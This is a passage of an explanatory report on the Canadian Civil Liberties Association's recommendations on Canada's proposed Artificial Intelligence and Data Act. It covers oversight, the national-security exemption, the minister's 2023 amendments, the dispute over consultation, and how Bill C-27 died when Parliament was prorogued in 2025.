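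The EU kept the risk tiers when it adopted its act in 2024. The original bans now apply, but an amendment has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is therefore still little experience of how these duties, which CCLA most wanted Canada to copy, work in practice.

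### Who would have enforced the act?

The minister responsible for AIDA would have overseen companies' compliance, with help from an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, and the minister would not have had to appoint one. Scassa notes that the minister was also responsible for supporting the growth of Canada's AI industry. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) likewise describes much of AIDA as explicitly tied to economic development.

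In Recommendation 17, CCLA asked for either an independent regulator or oversight shared between the minister and the Privacy Commissioner. It did not choose between these two quite different arrangements. Andrey thought the Privacy Commissioner had useful expertise but the risks of AI went beyond privacy. He preferred a commissioner appointed by Parliament who could take complaints from individuals and carry out audits before anything went wrong. His proposal was more complete than CCLA's, because an independent regulator who cannot receive complaints may miss many problems.

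#### Companies classifying their own systems

Section 7 left each company to assess whether its own system was high-impact. Konikoff and colleagues feared that businesses would avoid the label, and Recommendation 18 would have given the job to an independent assessor.

The bill did include some checks. A company had to record its reasons, the minister could demand those records without suspecting a violation, and breaking section 7 was an offence. The maximum fine for a company was $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. But these checks would have worked only if the minister used them, so they did not resolve the concern about independence.

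An assessor for every system would have been expensive. Section 7 applied to all AI systems in trade, so a company might have needed an outside assessment even for a spam filter. Andrey also warned that AI auditing was not yet an established practice and it was unclear whether computer scientists, accountants or lawyers should do it. Random checks by an independent regulator would have been more practical.

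#### Transparency for every system

Section 11 required a company to publish a plain-language description of a high-impact system, covering its intended or actual use, its outputs and the measures taken against harm. Recommendation 19 would have extended transparency duties to all AI systems. It suggested that companies explain how a system reached its decisions, what data they trained it on and how accurate it was.

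CCLA argued that people cannot complain about a system if they don't know that a company is using it. That is a good reason to tell patients that an AI system is helping with a diagnosis, one of the brief's examples, but a weaker reason to publish accuracy figures for every spam filter. The brief presents the EU's rules for lower-risk systems as the model, but it also says that the EU lets minimal-risk systems operate without restrictions. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, instead wanted Canada to add exceptions for systems that pose little or no risk.

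### National security and public bodies

Section 3(1) of AIDA exempted federal government institutions. Section 3(2) exempted any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, the electronic intelligence agency. The cabinet could add the heads of other federal or provincial departments and agencies to this list by regulation.

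Recommendation 20 would have deleted section 3(2). Tim McSorley made the same request at the hearing, as did his coalition, ICLMG, in its brief. He pointed out that a private company could build a surveillance tool for one of these agencies without assessing it for harm or bias, and that someone might then leak it, steal it or sell it abroad.

Deleting section 3(2) would have brought such companies within the act, but section 3(1) would still have excluded the agencies themselves. The brief cites a case in which facial recognition contributed to the immigration department's decision to revoke a woman's refugee status. That department is a federal institution, so Recommendation 20 would not have helped her. LEAF went further and proposed removing all of section 3. CCLA relied instead on Recommendations 21 and 22, which would have added the public sector to AIDA's purpose clause and changed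 the act's language throughout.

#### Could a trade law have covered the government?

AIDA relied on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade. That power probably could have supported Recommendation 20, since a company's sale of facial recognition to an intelligence agency is trade, unlike a police officer's use of the system to look for a suspect.

Parliament could have used its other powers to pass AI rules for federal bodies, whose handling of personal information it already regulates through the Privacy Act. But the provinces are responsible for their own departments, hospitals, and provincial and municipal police. A federal trade law could not have governed how those bodies used AI in their public duties, though it could have regulated their suppliers.

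AIDA's duties applied only to people acting "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", so adopting Recommendations 21 and 22 would have required the committee to write a second set of duties on a different constitutional basis. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay asked Konikoff what was stopping the bill from covering both sectors. Konikoff did not address the constitutional problem and answered that the bill did not go far enough to protect information.

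Andrey agreed with CCLA that AIDA created a double standard, because it would regulate companies that develop facial recognition but not the public servants who use it. He acknowledged that fixing this would not be "an easy amendment job" and urged Parliament to make AI rules for the public sector a priority. Separate legislation was the more realistic way to get what CCLA wanted. Even the EU's act, which covers public authorities, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

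### Amend it or start again?

The last recommendation, number 23, asked for annual reports and periodic reviews by Parliament. The CPPA already provided for a parliamentary review and AIDA did not, so the amendment would have been easy to draft. CCLA did not say how often the reviews should take place, but Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia wanted the first within two years.

At the hearing, Konikoff supported a right to object to automated decisions, which was not among the 23 recommendations. Savard-Tremblay had pointed out that Quebec's privacy law lets people have such decisions reviewed, whereas Bill C-27 only let them ask for an explanation. Konikoff suggested that AIDA could borrow from the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated systems. The brief mentions a "capacity to opt out", but Recommendation 19 leaves it out. The right would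 have fitted better in the CPPA, which already contained the right to an explanation and a complaints process. AIDA had neither, and the law firm BLG (2022) noted that it created no new individual rights.

Konikoff wanted the government to start over on AIDA, but not on the CPPA. When Van Bynen worried that this would leave Canada even further behind the technology, McSorley replied that the government already expected to need until 2025 to finish AIDA's regulations, and could use that time to consult the public and rewrite the act.

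Konikoff gave AIDA a final rating of two out of ten and said it failed on both fundamental rights and privacy. Polsky settled on one and a half, and Lawford gave it one point from himself and one from Sai. Andrey gave it three and thought it was at least well intended. Hatfield would not settle on a number because nobody knew what the final version would contain.

In its petition, CCLA made some demands that were not in the recommendations. It called for the Privacy Commissioner to take over oversight of AIDA, with extra funding, and for more scrutiny of how governments buy AI. It also called for a moratorium on facial recognition in industry until Canada had a robust legal framework for it. A moratorium would have kept Cadillac Fairview's cameras switched off, whereas CCLA's wider definition of harm would at most have required the company to assess and reduce the risk.

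## How did the association respond to the minister's amendments, and how did the bill die?

CCLA welcomed Champagne's promise to recognise privacy as a fundamental right but found much less to support in the rest of his amendments. In September 2023 it wanted him to remove AIDA from Bill C-27, and by April 2024 it was asking him to withdraw AIDA altogether.

On 25 September 2023, the day before INDU's hearings began, 45 organisations and experts, including CCLA, published an open letter to Champagne. CCLA's announcement, *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*, says the signatories wanted AIDA to go through Parliament separately. It also lists the minimum changes they would accept: recognising privacy as a human right, tightening loose definitions, consulting people outside the industry, ending ISED's sole control of AI regulation, and covering public bodies, including security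 agencies. The *Joint letter of concern* adds that removing AIDA would give INDU enough time for the privacy half of the bill.

### Amendments without a text

Champagne told INDU the next day that he had listened to the bill's critics. He outlined three changes to the CPPA: recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, stronger protection for children, and more freedom for the Privacy Commissioner to settle cases with companies. He also outlined five changes to AIDA:

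- a list of the kinds of system that count as high-impact
- separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT
- a clearer division of duties between those who develop a system and those who run it
- a stronger role for the AI and Data Commissioner
- closer alignment with the EU's AI Act and with definitions used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries

The minister had no text to hand out and said members would see the wording at clause-by-clause review, after the last witness had spoken. Brian Masse of the NDP asked how witnesses were supposed to comment on amendments nobody had seen (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 26 September 2023).

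In The Hill Times' *‘The devil’s in the details, and we don’t have any’*, Konikoff called the minister's appearance a "mixed bag". He was "pretty thrilled" that the government had accepted CCLA's first recommendation, on privacy as a fundamental right. But he thought announcing amendments just before witnesses were due to testify, possibly before anyone had written them, had "thrown a wrench" into the process.

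Opposition members felt the same way. On 28 September they interrupted the Privacy Commissioner's testimony and passed a motion by the Conservative Brad Vis that gave Champagne five business days to produce the amendments. Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, argued that Champagne had said only that he was willing to make amendments, not that he already had them. The commissioner waited more than an hour while members argued, then had to come back another day, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023).

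Champagne replied on 3 October with a 12-page letter that described the changes but still did not include their wording. (Walsh gives the date as 4 October, but the minister gave it as 3 October in his later letters.) After officials testified on 17 October, INDU asked for the full text of the CPPA amendments and agreed to wait for the AIDA ones until its hearings on AI.

#### The privacy amendments of 20 October

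On 20 October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) produced draft motions that added the word "fundamental" to the CPPA's purpose clause and a sentence to the bill's preamble calling privacy a fundamental right in Canada. Walsh notes that the Privacy Commissioner's 15 recommendations also included all three groups of privacy changes, so CCLA was not alone in asking for the new wording.

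CCLA had asked INDU to delete three of the five factors in section 12's test of appropriate purposes. The government's draft instead kept all five, required businesses to consider every other relevant factor, and mentioned minors under the sensitivity of information. This was probably better for privacy than CCLA's proposal, because it kept the proportionality factor and let the Privacy Commissioner look beyond the list.

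The draft did not change the exceptions to consent in section 18. Champagne had defended the legitimate interest exception on 26 September with the example of an online shop that gives a customer's address to a delivery service, but section 19 already allowed that transfer. His other example, a watch that measures its owner's pulse, also involves a service the customer has asked for, so neither example shows why businesses needed a broader exception.

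When Konikoff testified on 2 November, he had had access to the CPPA amendments for less than two weeks, and the AIDA amendments were still unpublished. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that "procedural hurdles" made it hard to fully discuss the bill and its possible amendments. He praised the minister for adding a fundamental right to privacy but said its biggest weakness was that it did not extend to AIDA. His objection was largely correct. The new sentence in the preamble would have introduced the whole bill, including AIDA, but a preamble only helps courts interpret a law, and AIDA's own purpose clause would still have contained no reference to privacy.

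### What did the November package change?

Champagne sent INDU the text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, 17 months after he had introduced the bill. With the explanatory notes, the package ran to 38 pages. In it, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) set out seven classes of high-impact system, covering:

1. decisions about employment
2. decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order
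3. biometric identification without consent, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies
7. police work

The following table compares CCLA's main demands with the October and November texts.

| CCLA's demand | The minister's text | Result |
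|---|---|---|
| Privacy as a fundamental right in the CPPA | Added to the preamble and purpose clause | Met |
| The same right in AIDA | No change to AIDA's purpose clause | Not met |
| A definition of sensitive information that includes biometric data | No definition | Not met |
| Fewer exceptions to consent | Section 18 unchanged | Not met |
| A wider definition of harm | Definition unchanged | Not met |
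| High-impact systems defined in the act | Seven classes, which the cabinet could change by regulation | Partly met |
| Independent oversight of AIDA | A stronger commissioner, still inside ISED | Partly met |
| Independent assessment of systems | Outside checks for general-purpose systems only | Partly met |
| Transparency for all AI systems | A duty to tell people when they might mistake an AI system for a person | Partly met |
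| No exemption for national security | Exemption unchanged | Not met |
| Annual reports and reviews by Parliament | An annual report, but no review | Partly met |

The seven classes addressed the criticism that AIDA's main duties applied to nobody until the cabinet made regulations, but companies would still have needed regulations to know how to carry out many of those duties. Before changing the list of classes, the cabinet would have had to consider effects on human rights and wider social harms. This requirement reflected some of CCLA's concerns, but the definition of harm stayed as narrow as before.

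The biometric class had a gap that matters for CCLA's main example. Clearview AI's database identifies people, so it would probably have counted as high-impact. But Cadillac Fairview's cameras are not known to have identified anyone, and they estimated age and gender, which are not behaviour or a state of mind. AIDA's main duties might therefore not have applied to the cameras, even after the amendments.

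Another change was more helpful to CCLA's case. The original bill let the minister shut down a system only in cases of serious and imminent harm. The new text also allowed such an order when a company had broken the act and the minister was satisfied that the problem could not be fixed. A company that failed to deal with bias in a high-impact system could have lost the right to run it.

#### A stronger commissioner in the same department

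The amendments would have moved the power to investigate from the minister to the AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner could have demanded a company's reasons for how it classified its system and told the company whether they were right. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing.

These were improvements, but the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED. Only the minister could have ordered a company to correct a violation or shut down a system. If nobody held the post, the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers too. Konikoff had told The Hill Times that he wanted a body outside ISED, and the package did not provide one.

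The government also said it would not extend AIDA to public bodies because they already have stricter duties under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and federal institutions follow a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions. AIDA would still have covered companies that sell high-impact systems to police forces, courts and hospitals. That was a reasonable answer about suppliers, but it did not justify exempting companies that build systems under the direction of intelligence agencies.

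### The dispute over consultation

Champagne had told INDU in September that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill. INDU asked for details, and on 21 November Champagne (2023) supplied a list of 314. He described the outreach on AIDA as proactive and said it had included academics, civil society and businesses with a range of views.

Microsoft appears in the list on its own at least 14 times, and the Canadian Marketing Association 12 times. CCLA appears once, on 18 January 2023, when it met Jaxson Khan, an aide in the minister's office. The government met other critics more often. The list has four meetings with the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, three with Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who signed the joint letters, and seven with Teresa Scassa.

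All the meetings on the list took place after Champagne introduced the bill, so they could not answer CCLA's complaint that the government drafted AIDA with virtually no consultation. The list does show that officials heard many objections before they wrote the amendments, and the November package reflects some of them.

In a letter to INDU on 6 December, Clement disputed the total too, arguing that the number of meetings with businesses, academics and civil society was well below 300. The government's list also includes meetings with the Privacy Commissioner's office, financial regulators and foreign governments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

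#### Was there time to start again?

In his letter of 28 November, Champagne argued that Parliament needed to pass AIDA immediately. Otherwise, he wrote, AI systems would stay unregulated in Canada for many more years, people would find it hard to trust them, and investors would face uncertainty. He had told INDU in September that he expected Canada to have a legal framework before the EU's took effect.

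On 2 November, Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia questioned why Canada needed to move before its peers. He feared that weak rules written in a hurry would make the country a dumping ground for AI practices that the United States and the EU did not allow. His argument is a good reason not to race to be first, but having no rules in the meantime also has drawbacks. The government weakened its own case for speed by taking 17 months to produce corrections to its bill.

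### From new hearings to withdrawal

On 14 December, CCLA signed a second joint letter with 11 other organisations and 18 individuals. BCCLA's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023) asked INDU to recommend a full consultation that ISED would not lead alone. It also asked the committee to restart the AIDA hearings separately from those on privacy, so that earlier witnesses could return to discuss the new text.

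The request for new hearings was well founded. The November package was about as long as the original act, and Konikoff had testified 26 days before it appeared. None of the earlier witnesses, or those who had submitted more than 40 briefs, had been able to read it.

INDU did not start over. Some people were able to respond at the remaining hearings, but CCLA was not among them. At one hearing, a witness who had worked on the Dais' submission discussed the minister's list of classes (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, meeting 111).

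Some of CCLA's allies then drafted detailed amendments of their own. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, dated 1 March 2024, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) proposed an AI commissioner who would report to Parliament and accept complaints from the public, and a parliamentary review of the act every three years. They still wanted INDU to remove AIDA from the bill, and offered the amendments only in case it refused. Konikoff's predecessor, Brenda McPhail, signed as an individual, but CCLA did not sign. That does not show that CCLA disagreed, since many of the proposals resemble those in its September brief.

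CCLA did sign the third joint letter, ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), on 24 April. The letter asked Champagne himself to withdraw AIDA, consult widely and introduce a revised version. Twenty-four organisations signed it, twice as many as in December, along with 34 individuals. Konikoff signed separately, with the University of Toronto as his affiliation.

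The group now included Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a public employees' union and a firearms organisation. Their letter cited the Assembly of First Nations, which had objected that the government had held no nation-to-nation consultation on the bill. It also cited the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's call for more consultation.

Business groups and rights organisations still disagreed about the law, even though they agreed about the process. In February, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked INDU to adopt its own amendments, which would have changed the definition of high-impact systems, the classes on services, biometric data and content moderation, and the provisions on criminal enforcement. A new consultation would have had to settle the same conflicts, but it would at least have let the two sides argue over a text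 that everyone had seen.

### How did the bill die?

Committees normally take clauses in order during clause-by-clause review, and Bill C-27 put the whole CPPA in clause 2 and the whole of AIDA in clause 39. INDU would therefore probably have had to deal with the privacy and tribunal acts before it voted on the AI provisions. It never completed its review or reported the bill back to the House.

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberal Party had chosen a new leader. The same day, at his request, the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. This ended the session, and Bill C-27 died along with all other government bills that had not passed.

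The House can agree to revive such a bill in the next session at the stage it had reached. The House had no chance to revive Bill C-27, because Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return.

Prorogation legally ended the bill, but it does not explain why the bill was still in committee almost 11 months after the last witness testified. Well-documented earlier delays include the slow second reading, the months that passed before INDU began its study, and the dispute over the missing amendments, which interrupted the first hearings.

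The committee also had other work. At Konikoff's hearing, members agreed to use a meeting the following week to study Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal fund for green technology. The witnesses invited to that meeting had declined. From late September 2024, a dispute over documents about the fund blocked most government business in the House. Committees could still meet, so the dispute does not explain the slow review, but it would have held up the bill's later stages.

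The joint letter of September 2023 had warned that AIDA would take time away from the privacy reform. The privacy act could plausibly have passed if the government had split the bill. But the CPPA also faced serious disputes, including over the tribunal and the exceptions to consent, and might have stalled anyway.

### Federal policy after Bill C-27

When the bill died, PIPEDA remained in force and Canada still had no general federal law on AI. In May 2025, Carney appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first minister of artificial intelligence. In a speech that June, Solomon said the government would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. He planned new privacy legislation but did not intend to bring AIDA back in its old form.

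This separated privacy from AI, as CCLA had wanted, but the stronger AI law it had hoped for did not follow. The government held a 30-day public consultation on AI in October 2025, but it dealt with a national strategy rather than a draft law, and ISED again ran it.
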